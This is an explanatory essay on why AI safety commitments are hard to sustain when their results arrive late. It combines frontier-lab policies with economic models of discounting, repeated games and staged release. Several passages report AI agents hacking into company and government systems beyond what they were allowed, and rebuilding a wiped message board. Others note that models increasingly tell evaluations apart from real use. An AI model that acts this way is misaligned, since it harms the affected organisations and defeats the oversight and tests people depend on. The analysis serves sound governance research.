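# Sustaining AI safety commitments when results arrive late

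## What AI safety commitments promise, and why their results come late

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer or a government to take, or refrain from, a stated action for the sake of safety. The best-known ones come from the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and acting on the results. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published such a protocol, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

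Developers sustain a safety regime, meaning a set of rules, checks and limits, by keeping their commitments over time. As soon as the regime takes effect, a developer has to pay for tests and safeguards, hold back a product, or let a rival go first. The benefit is the prevention of harm, which becomes visible late or never.

### Where a developer decides something

Four terms recur in these promises. In a training run, a developer feeds a model large amounts of text, images or audio and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes. The first part of the run, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks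 and behaviour. An evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using the model, often for research towards the next one. A public release gives outsiders access, either through an online service that the company can alter or switch off, or by letting them download the weights, which nobody can then recall.

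A developer can stop or go ahead at each of these points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced decisions about three different points. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, set a 14-day wait before staff may use a newly trained model for AI research, and paused the general release of new advanced models.

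Those are the large decisions, but companies also make many smaller ones. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as only the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, and outsiders see almost none of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that legal duties apply mainly to external release, so governments and the public can see little of a model that a company is still using only internally.

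### If-then commitments

Many of the companies' promises are conditional. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready.

In the primer's main example, the "if", or tripwire, is that a model can advise a malicious person, in conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get hold of them. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it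 can. If a model lacks the capability, its developer has to do little beyond the testing. This is a good part of the appeal, because people who think the danger is near and people who think it is remote can sign the same commitment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are promises of this kind in use. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

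OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

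Two years and eight months therefore passed between the first version of the promise and the first serious test of its most demanding clause. During that time the clause required very little of OpenAI. Within two weeks of the August announcement, the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite was prompted by models approaching or reaching the thresholds. It may strengthen the promise as easily as weaken it, but the sequence shows that the main burden of an if-then commitment can also come late, which makes such a promise easier to make than to keep.

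### From a decision to a response

Several things happen before anyone corrects a developer's decision: the decision has an effect, somebody detects the effect, somebody traces it to its cause, the news gets out, and somebody responds. Each step takes time, for different reasons.

The effect itself can be slow to appear. A choice about training data matters only after training ends and someone uses the model in a way that the choice affects. Misuse happens only once someone attempts it. If the developer has published the weights, copies stay in circulation, so no one can say at any point that all the effects have appeared.

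Problems are detected only if someone looks and understands what they see. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (models that pursue a task on their own, using tools) during internal training and tests in May 2026, but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic went through roughly 141,000 existing records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluations before release could also miss dangerous capabilities because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

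Attribution was quick in the Hugging Face case. The company detected an intrusion in July, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. KTVU also lists attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence. Even a failed hack can leave traces. Harms that build up gradually are much harder to trace, because responsibility is spread across the people who build the model, build applications on it, deploy those applications and use them.

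The public may not know what a company knows about its models. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, more than three months earlier. Some secrecy is legitimate, such as to protect trade secrets or the security of the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of models they use internally, either publicly or in periodic private reports to regulators. Periodic reports would help, but an event that happened the day after one report would not be covered until the next.

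The last step is the response. A company can change a setting in an afternoon, but major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Someone then has to find out whether the correction worked, which means going through the chain again. After OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents were using and wiped their message board, the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

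All these cases began with something going wrong. When a commitment succeeds, there is no break-in to detect and nothing to trace. The most anyone could observe is less harm than there would have been without the commitment, which requires data from many releases and a fair idea of how much harm would otherwise have occurred.

### Outcome lag and compliance lag

Feedback lag is the time between a decision and usable information about it. One kind, the outcome lag, is the time until the decision's harm or benefit becomes visible. The other, the compliance lag, is the time until others can see whether the developer kept its promise.

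An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could establish on the fifteenth day whether staff had observed the company's 14-day wait. But it might take years to learn whether the wait prevented anything, and the answer may never be known.

People have considerable control over the compliance lag because it depends on who may inspect what, and when. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies state before a training run which teams will evaluate the model and how many weeks they will have. Outsiders could check that statement against what happened at the evaluation stage, and again at release. At present they often can't. Companies tend to rely on internal, proprietary tests, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult for third parties to verify whether a model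 has crossed a threshold. This is a problem for if-then commitments because outsiders can't distinguish a company that crossed the threshold and kept quiet from one that never reached it. Bengio and colleagues found little external assessment of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised audits.

Lags differ in how long they are, how much their length varies from one time to the next, and whether the information is certain to arrive. Together, these three properties make up the lag structure.

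### Outstanding decisions

A long lag does the most damage where decisions follow one another quickly. Outstanding decisions are the later decisions of the same kind that a developer takes before the result of the first is known. Their number is roughly the lag divided by the interval between decisions:

outstanding decisions = feedback lag ÷ interval between decisions

A hypothetical company releases a model every two months, and the results of each model's safeguards take six months to show. After the January release, it releases models in March, May and July, the last just as the January results arrive. If January's safeguards were faulty or needlessly strict, the company has by then repeated the mistake three times.

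If the company instead releases every month, six decisions are awaiting results at any time rather than three, even though the lag is the same. Faster development can therefore worsen feedback even when no stage of the process slows down. Larger steps between releases have a similar effect because each release still awaiting results carries more risk. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

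To learn January's result before the next release, the invented company would have to wait the full six months. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training, which it made for staffing and technical changes, was about a quarter as long. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waited out a long outcome lag before every release could easily lose its lead.

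A variable lag also makes it harder to tell which release caused a harm. Suppose the invented company is again making a release every two months, and a harm surfaces in November. If the lag is always six months, the May release is to blame. If the lag ranges from two to ten months, with the same average of six, the cause could be any of the five releases from January to September. An absence of harm is also weaker evidence of safety when some harms never surface. If they always surfaced within six months, seeing none by the end of July would be good evidence that the January release was safe.

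### The learning problem and the incentive problem

Late results cause two kinds of trouble, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

One problem is that nobody can learn whether the rule works. Suppose a company holds back a model for three months to add safeguards, and no disaster follows. The safeguards may have prevented one, but it is also possible that the model was harmless, that no attacker tried, or that it caused harm nobody has yet traced. Neither outsiders nor the company, however conscientious, can tell these possibilities apart. Better tests exist in principle, but they are slow. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal test for the weapons tripwire. It would give people without expertise a laboratory and the model, and see whether they got further than a control group without the model. Even safe approximations of this test take a long time. Most evaluators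 use quicker question sets that are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has reached it.

The other problem is incentives. Amodei described his company's delays as costly, and that cost falls on shareholders, staff and customers, while the benefit goes to people who will never know they were in danger. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, in which private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. However, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. A single day's price so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence, but a company may well get some credit as soon as it makes a promise. That credit would be for the announcement, and would come before anyone could check whether the company kept its word.

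A company may lack the incentive to take a precaution even when it knows the precaution works. If an experiment proved that a three-month hold prevents one serious attack in every ten releases, the company would still lose three months of sales to protect strangers. Good incentives don't solve the learning problem either. A company that would suffer all the harm itself, as with the theft of its own trade secrets, might still have no idea whether its precautions worked. A shorter compliance lag helps mainly with incentives, because customers, investors and regulators can reward or punish what they can see. They still can't tell from compliance alone whether the rule was a good one. Competition is a separate problem. Rivals would take business from a company that waits even if every result arrived immediately, so a broken promise is not in itself evidence that late results were the cause.

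How long can a safety regime last without visible results, and which lag structures help or hurt it? A longer lag may sometimes help, because it hides the failure of a bad rule as well as the success of a good one. A rule whose failures nobody sees may outlive one that people can test.

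## Models of promises whose benefits arrive late

Economists have studied promises with late benefits for decades, mostly in models of savers, cartels and manufacturers. These models simplify heavily, but they can be used to calculate how late the benefits can arrive before a promise breaks down. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for an AI developer, so the numbers are illustrative.

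### What an accident-free year shows

Suppose that a safety rule either halves the yearly risk of a serious accident, from 10% to 5%, or does nothing, and that an observer starts with even odds between the two. The chance of a year without an accident is 95% if the rule works and 90% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each accident-free year multiplies the odds that the rule works by the ratio of those two chances:

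odds after n accident-free years = starting odds × (0.95 ÷ 0.90)^n

The ratio is about 1.056, so one good year raises the observer's confidence from 50% to just over 51%. Ten good years raise the odds to 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%, takes about 55 good years. If a company rewrites its rule after three years, it will have learned almost nothing about the old version from a clean record.

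A run of 55 good years is also unlikely. Even under a working rule, each year carries a 5% risk of an accident, so the chance of such a run is only 6%. An accident is twice as likely under a useless rule as under a working one, so it halves the odds that the rule works, and it takes about 13 good years to restore them. Once the observer allows for the accidents that happen even under a working rule, the odds take about 180 years to reach 20 to 1 (averaging the logarithm of the odds). A single decade's record can easily mislead. A useless rule has a 35% chance of no accidents in its first ten years, while a working rule has a 40% chance of at least one.

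The wait is longer when accidents are rarer. If the rule cuts a yearly risk of 1% to 0.5%, the observer needs almost 600 years instead of 55. Missing information also lengthens the wait. If half of all accidents never come to light, the observer needs about 115 years instead of 55. A fixed outcome lag has a much smaller effect by itself. If every accident surfaces exactly two years after the decision that caused it, the observer needs 57 years. The lag becomes serious when the rule or the technology changes in the meantime, because the results then apply to a version that is no longer in use.

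In theory, companies could gather evidence faster by pooling their accident records. Ten companies that follow the same rule and face equal, independent risks would supply 55 company-years of evidence in five and a half years. But frontier developers have different models and safeguards, and one flaw in a widely used tool could affect several of them at once. A developer that wants to justify a precaution against rare accidents will therefore have to rely on something other than its accident record.

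### Promises that look good only from a distance

Even a company that is certain a precaution works may fail to take it. A lecture by the Harvard economist David Laibson, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), opens with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, then delays both by a week. Someone might choose the shorter massage today but the longer one for next week, although the extra wait is an hour in both cases. When next week comes, that person will want to switch to the shorter one.

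Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but its maker will later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. According to Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Strotz was the first economist to formalise this problem and the demand for commitment it creates, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz showed that the problem arises whenever people discount the future at a rate that is not constant.

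Laibson's own version uses only two numbers. The discount factor, δ, reduces the value of a unit once for each period of delay. Present bias, β, is an extra discount applied once to everything that is not immediate. A unit received now is worth 1, a unit next period βδ, a unit in two periods βδ², and so on.

Take a company that can pay a cost of 1 each month for a precaution, and suppose that each month's payment prevents harm worth 2 to the company L months later. Let δ be 0.95 and β be 0.7. In December, the company considers promising to start in January. Both the January payment and its benefit lie in the future, so β applies to both and cancels out. The promise is worth making if

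2 × 0.95^L ≥ 1

which holds for lags of up to 13 months. In January, the payment is immediate and β reduces only the benefit. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

0.7 × 2 × 0.95^L ≥ 1

which holds only up to 6 months. With a lag of 7 to 13 months, therefore, the company makes the promise and then breaks it. At 10 months, for example, the benefit looks worth 1.20 per unit of cost in December but only 0.84 in January.

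If the lag is longer than 13 months, the company never makes the promise. The model therefore predicts broken promises at intermediate lags and no promises at long ones, so a study of only the promises that companies have made would miss the effect of long lags. A larger benefit shifts the range of lags at which the company breaks its promise, but doesn't narrow it. If the benefit is 4 instead of 2, the company keeps its promise at lags of up to 20 months and breaks it at lags of 21 to 27. The range is still seven months wide because its width depends only on β and δ. Without present bias (β = 1), the range disappears and the company keeps every promise it would make.

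The outcome depends on whether the company foresees its own reversal. A naive company expects in December to act in January as planned. In January, it postpones the precaution until February, and it may do the same every month, sincerely intending each time to act the next month. A sophisticated company knows that it will be tempted to delay, so with a 10-month lag it either makes no promise or looks for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises its own later choices. Strotz described using such a device himself when he chose to receive his annual salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money earlier.

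The required penalty can be small. At a lag of 10 months, the benefit falls short of the cost by 0.16 in January, so an immediate fine of 0.17 keeps the company to its plan. A late fine must be larger because the company discounts it by β and δ too. If outsiders take six months to discover the breach and collect, the fine must be about 0.31, and if they take a year, about 0.43. A shorter compliance lag makes a given penalty more effective, even if the precaution's benefit arrives no sooner.

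Arranging such a penalty is harder than calculating it. Laibson explains that a person who signs a contract to restrain a later self can renegotiate it when the time comes. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's likely loss. If a developer promises to pay a charity if it skips a safety test, the charity might be unable to collect because it loses nothing when the test is skipped.

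Laibson's model has a gentler device: savers hold part of their wealth in an asset that they can sell at any time, but the money arrives one period after they decide to sell. The delay protects this wealth from sudden temptation. A notice period would do the same for the company, which could decide to drop the precaution at any time, but the decision would take effect a month later. In January, the company would then be deciding about February. Both cost and benefit would again lie in the future, so β cancels out and the precaution looks worth keeping at any lag of up to 13 months. One month's notice closes the whole gap, provided that the company can't waive the notice as easily as it could have dropped the precaution.

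A company may not have a present bias at all. *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an essay on impulsiveness, argues that most behavioural economists adopted Laibson's formula largely because it is easy to work with. The case for applying it to organisations is weaker still, because the evidence Laibson cites concerns animals and individual people. However, he analyses a person as a series of selves who take turns making decisions, and a company that changes its executives every few years does consist of different decision-makers. An executive who will leave before the benefit arrives may discount it much as β does in Laibson's formula.

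A plan can also be time-inconsistent without any present bias, when other people act on it before it is carried out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. A government that promises low inflation may gain from a burst of inflation once employers and unions have agreed wages based on that promise. This is one argument for independent central banks. Likewise, a developer that promises restraint could have more reason to race ahead once its rivals have slowed down.

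### Rivals who find out late

Two companies promise each other not to do a risky kind of training. Every month, each company either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it. A company earns c a month while both keep the promise, d while it alone cheats, and p after both have abandoned the promise, where d > c > p. Each threatens to abandon the promise for good as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated.

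If the discovery comes L months late, the cheat earns d in the month of the first breach and in the L months after it. From then on it earns p. The first L + 1 months carry a share of 1 − δ^(L+1) of the total weight that the company gives to all months from now on, and the later months carry the rest. Restraint therefore pays if

c ≥ (1 − δ^(L+1)) × d + δ^(L+1) × p

which rearranges to

δ^(L+1) ≥ (d − c) ÷ (d − p)

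With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so restraint requires each company to care at least half as much about the month in which retaliation starts as about the present month. If each company sees the other's cheating immediately, δ must be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.71 with a lag of one month, 0.79 with two months and about 0.89 with five.

A monthly δ of 0.89 can be hard to reach, even though ordinary interest rates imply a figure above 0.99, because δ also reflects how likely the companies are to be in the same situation next month. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, notes that δ can stand for the probability of another round. Suppose a company discounts money at 0.99 a month and sees a 10% chance each month that the race will be over. Its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891, which is just enough to support restraint at a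 lag of five months but not six. A bigger prize for cheating raises the required δ. If d is 9, a five-month lag requires a δ of 0.95. Belief in an imminent, decisive breakthrough would therefore undermine an agreement whose compliance lag was tolerable in calmer times.

One participant who sees the others' actions immediately can offset much of the delay. In Kinateder's example with three players, restraint requires a δ of at least 1/3 if everyone sees everyone else's actions immediately. If two of the players observe each other one period late while the third still observes both immediately, the requirement rises to about 0.41, compared with 0.58 if all three observe one another a period late. However long the lag between the first two, the requirement never exceeds 0.5, provided that at least one other player sees each player's actions immediately.

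The alert player makes this difference by retaliating promptly, which cuts the cheater's gains before the other players notice. An outside evaluator who sees a breach immediately but is not allowed to publish or penalize it would not have the same effect.

Companies also have to decide when to respond to what they learn. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) studies players who receive information at different and unpredictable times. If a company retaliates on early news, a rival that doesn't yet know the news is out may mistake the retaliation for an unprovoked breach. In the paper's solution, each player waits to respond until the others have almost certainly seen the same information.

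If no lag exceeds two months, the players can treat the calendar as three separate games. One is played in January, April, July and October, another in February, May, August and November, and the third in the remaining months. A company's choice in April depends only on what happened in January and in earlier months of the same game, even if news from February has already arrived. Each game then works like one without any lag, played every three months with a discount factor of δ³. The same reasoning for lags of up to L months gives δ^(L+1), the expression in the threshold above.

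Fudenberg and colleagues extend the method to lags with no upper limit and to information that sometimes never arrives. Cooperation can survive both if information is rarely lost and the players are patient enough. The results also depend on conditions that AI companies can't assume will hold. Every piece of information has to carry a date so that the players know which month it refers to. A compliance log could meet this condition, but a harm that might stem from any of several releases could not. With more than two players, the result also relies on messages that travel faster than the original information, so that the players can tell one another what they have seen.

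The chance that nobody ever discovers the cheating is more damaging than a modest lag. In the two-company example with a one-month lag, a 40% chance that the cheating stays secret forever raises the required δ from 0.71 to 0.91. If that chance exceeds 50%, no amount of patience is enough.

Making the lag unpredictable slightly lowers the required δ, even when the average lag stays the same. If discovery is equally likely to come immediately or after two months, the average lag is one month, but the required δ is 0.68, slightly lower than with a certain lag of one month. Because a cheat discounts later months more heavily, the chance of immediate retaliation deters it more than the chance of a longer reprieve encourages it. An inspector who arrives at unpredictable times can therefore deter cheating slightly better than one who comes on a fixed schedule with the same average delay, as long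 as the inspector never accuses an honest company.

### How delay can help when evidence is noisy

Real evidence does produce false alarms. A careful developer may have an accident through bad luck, and a careless one may go a year without one. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares a fall in the interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reporting of results. All three have the same effect when information is perfect. When it is imperfect, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but if the rate is already low, faster reporting and more frequent decisions always narrow it.

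Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, give a formula for how much a delay can help. A firm sells to a succession of customers who can't see how much care it takes. It earns 1 per period if it works carefully and customers buy, and it saves a further G if it skimps. The letters p and q now stand for probabilities: p is the chance of a bad product when the firm is careful, and q is the higher chance when it skimps. Neither the firm nor its customers learn a product's quality until some time after the sale. For a patient enough firm, the highest average profit that it can sustain is

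v* = 1 − [1 ÷ (1 + E)] × [G ÷ (q/p − 1)]

where E is the expected number of periods, with later periods discounted by δ, before the first result for any product becomes public. The most the firm could earn by being careful all the time is 1. The amount subtracted is the cost of punishing it for bad luck.

With G = 0.5 and q twice as large as p, v* is 0.50 if results are immediate. For example, suppose the chance of a bad product is 10% when the firm is careful (p) and 20% when it skimps (q). Skimping saves 0.5 and raises the chance of a bad product by ten percentage points, so customers have to threaten the firm with a loss of 5 after each bad product to deter skimping. A careful firm still has a bad product one time in ten, so it loses 0.5 per period on average, which is half of what it earns.

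If each result arrives exactly one period late, v* rises to 0.75 for a δ near 1. Customers can pool two results and punish the firm only if both are bad. This happens to a careful firm one time in a hundred, and skimping once doubles the chance to two in a hundred. The threatened loss has to be 50 instead of 5, but a careful firm suffers it so rarely that its average loss is again 0.5, now spread over two periods of work. Pooling works because the delay forces the firm to choose its effort for both products before it knows either result. Without the lag, a firm whose first product turned out well would know that it was safe from punishment and could skimp on the second.

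This sketch ignores discounting within each pair of periods and the overlap between pairs, since each pair begins before the previous result is in. Obara and Bhaskar handle the overlap with two alternating sequences of periods, much as Fudenberg and colleagues divide the calendar. Obara and Bhaskar's 2019 draft contains a proof that a patient firm can reach v*. It gives only informal arguments for the claim that no firm can do better and for the general result about variable lags, with formal proofs to be added.

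The draft also shows that an unpredictable lag is worse than a fixed one of the same average length. If a result is equally likely to arrive immediately or two periods late, v* is about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for a fixed lag of one period. Each result takes one period on average, but several are on their way at once, and pooling ends when the first arrives. The first news comes immediately with probability 1/2, after one period with probability 1/4 and after two with probability 1/4, so the average wait is 0.75 periods. The gap in v* is larger when the lag varies more. If half the results are immediate and half take ten periods, v* is 0.75, compared with 0.92 for a fixed lag of the same average length, five periods.

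Variation in the lag therefore helps a little when evidence is perfect, because a firm that cheats fears early discovery, but it hurts when evidence is noisy. Pooling noisy results protects an honest firm from bad luck, and results that arrive early are not pooled with the rest. A regulator who knows only the average lag can't tell whether making the lag more regular would help.

### Clear breaches and ambiguous accidents

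In *Dynamic Games with Information Lag*, Bhaskar and Obara (2010) state that a lag often improves efficiency if monitoring is imperfect, but never if it is perfect. A delay postpones retaliation in either case. When evidence is noisy, it also reduces the harm that false alarms do to honest firms, but perfect evidence produces no false alarms, so there is no such harm to reduce.

The drawback is the size of the punishment. The table compares the two examples for lags of fixed length. The last column gives the loss customers must threaten if they pool one more result than the lag has periods and punish only when every result is bad.

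| Lag in periods | δ needed for restraint, perfect evidence | v* for a very patient firm, noisy evidence | Threatened loss, noisy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 500,000 |

A firm can't lose more than the total value of its future profits. With immediate results, a δ of about 0.91 makes those profits valuable enough for the threatened loss of 5 to be credible. With a lag of one period, the threatened loss must be 50, and even a δ of 0.98 is too low, because a profit of 0.75 per period is then worth only about 38 in total. At a lag of five, no real company could be patient enough. Customers could use a milder rule, such as punishing the firm when four of six results are bad, but honest firms would then be punished more often and some of the gain from waiting would be lost.

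The required loss grows this fast because bad results are rare. If a careful firm instead had a bad result half the time and a skimping firm always had one, the ratio of q to p would still be 2, so v* would be the same at every lag, but the threatened loss at a lag of five would be only 32. Pooling late results is therefore more promising for frequent, ambiguous measures, such as minor faults found in routine audits, than for catastrophes, where it would be unacceptable to wait for six in a row before a developer faced consequences.

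Better evidence can produce the same saving without the wait. If bad results are five times as likely under skimping, rather than twice as likely, v* is 0.875 with no lag. With the weaker evidence, the firm would need a fixed lag of three periods to reach the same value. A more accurate test is therefore usually a better choice than a later verdict, because it doesn't require extra patience.

The model also fits AI developers poorly because delay helps Obara and Bhaskar's firm stay honest only while the firm itself doesn't know the results. AI companies often know first, as Google did with Gemini's intrusions. A developer that privately sees a good result early could relax its precautions for the rest of the period, and one that sees a bad result could use the delay to prepare its defence. Keeping results private in this way lengthens the delay for rivals and regulators without providing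 the benefit that the formula describes.

Which lag a regime should shorten thus depends on what it is measuring. It is usually clear whether and when a company ran a promised test, so the calculation for perfect evidence applies and faster disclosure is better. It is much less clear whether one accident shows that a company was careless, so there may be good reason to collect several results before imposing a penalty. The public can still learn of each accident promptly. The judgement about blame should wait, but only if the developer can't use the delay to cut corners unseen.

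## Models of when to release a risky technology

The models in the last section take release dates as given, but developers choose those dates, and their choice affects what anyone can learn about a technology and when. An early release produces evidence from real use but exposes people to harms that nobody has recognised yet. A later release leaves more time for research and testing, but these may miss harms that appear only in use.

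### Learning by deploying and learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. In their model, an economy can move its industries one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, the harm comes to light at a random time that doesn't depend on how many industries use it, and some industries that have switched by then can't switch back.

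In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and a harm that exists takes 20 years on average to surface. Each quiet year makes harm less likely:

odds of harm after t quiet years = 0.25 × e^(−0.05t)

The chance of harm is still about 8% after 20 years without harm and 3% after 40. In this model, the best plan is therefore to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where harm would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the first industries should switch sooner (after roughly 9 years instead of 18, by the paper's formula), but full adoption takes almost 60 years. It takes longer because a technology that improves faster does more damage if it is harmful, and because delay gives up little when most of the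 benefits lie far in the future. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption that waiting is enough to reveal harms with the assumption that people must use the technology to discover them. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of full use that a planner allows.

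For example, suppose that a period of full use brings a benefit of 1, that a harmful technology also causes damage of 3.5, and that the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. If nobody could learn, release would pay only if the chance of harm were below 29%. If a full release reveals any harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, release pays up to a 43% chance of harm. At 30%, the planner expects to lose 0.05 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, because the technology stays in use only if it has proved harmless. (Gans's draft has a minus sign instead of a plus in its formula for this threshold. The 43% follows from the payoffs in his proof.)

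If the planner can't withdraw the technology, a full release at a 30% chance of harm is too dangerous, but a first release at about 46% of full use is worthwhile. At a 20% chance, the best first release is about 83% of full use. Without learning, the planner would have released nothing at 30% and everything at 20%, so the prospect of learning leads a pessimistic planner to release more at first and an optimistic one to release less.

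This all depends on the harm appearing within the first period. If the outcome lag is longer, the planner learns nothing in time for the second decision, and the threshold falls back from 43% to 29%. If a model runs on the developer's own servers and its faults show up within weeks, the developer can reasonably argue that it has to release the model to learn about it. The argument is much weaker for a model whose weights the developer publishes, or for harms that take years to build up.

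A limited trial is a middle option between releasing a technology and waiting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) concludes that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to achieve the best outcome. If testing is cheap, mandatory tests combined with liability for the harm a developer's algorithm causes come close. A revised version from May 2026 proposes a two-stage procedure that does achieve the best outcome in its model. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox, meaning a restricted trial, and after a trial it chooses between public release and withdrawal. A tax equal to the expected harm falls short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each believes.

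Economists disagree about which kind of learning a small trial provides. Gans describes it as learning without real adoption, while Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class Gans's work as learning by doing. The answer probably depends on the harm. A trial with a few hundred users could expose a faulty safety filter, but it might miss the harm in Gans's example of a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first and changes people's behaviour only once it is in wide use.

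### A cap that moves with the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology, and this level can never fall. What people know depends on both the level and the date. Raising the level reveals some things immediately, waiting reveals others, and some side effects become visible only once the level is high enough and enough time has passed.

The firm is too eager from society's point of view, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or what it has learned privately. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the level at each date that the regulator revises as information arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out the level it would choose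 at each date if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

Suppose a technology can run in each of two years as a pilot at level 1 or in full at level 10. Each level adds 1 a year to social welfare if the technology is good and subtracts 2 if it is bad, and the chance that it is good is 70%. A year of the pilot reveals which it is. Ignoring discounting, an immediate full launch is worth 2 to society. A pilot followed by a full launch only if the technology is good is worth 6.5, even though the pilot must continue if it is bad. A firm that bears only a quarter of the harm would prefer the immediate full launch, which is worth 11 to the firm, to starting with the pilot, which is worth 7.4. The regulator should therefore cap the level at 1 in the first year, then raise the cap to 10 if the technology is good and leave it at 1 if it is bad.

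Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is a worst-case guarantee. The regulator compares rules by how badly each could turn out, across every way the firm might learn and every degree of excess eagerness the model allows. No rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder half of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. A firm stays below the cap only if it has a reason to be cautious, and because the firm is more eager than society, society has at least as much reason. In the example, a firm whose private tests show the technology is bad won't start the pilot, which spares society the harm.

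To get this guarantee, the regulator must also hold a firm at level 1 for a year when the firm's private tests show that the technology is good, and society loses 9 as a result. The regulator can't let this firm go ahead because it can't tell the firm apart from one that cares little about harm. A regulator with a good idea of what firms know might therefore get a better average result from another rule, but it would risk a worse result if that idea were wrong.

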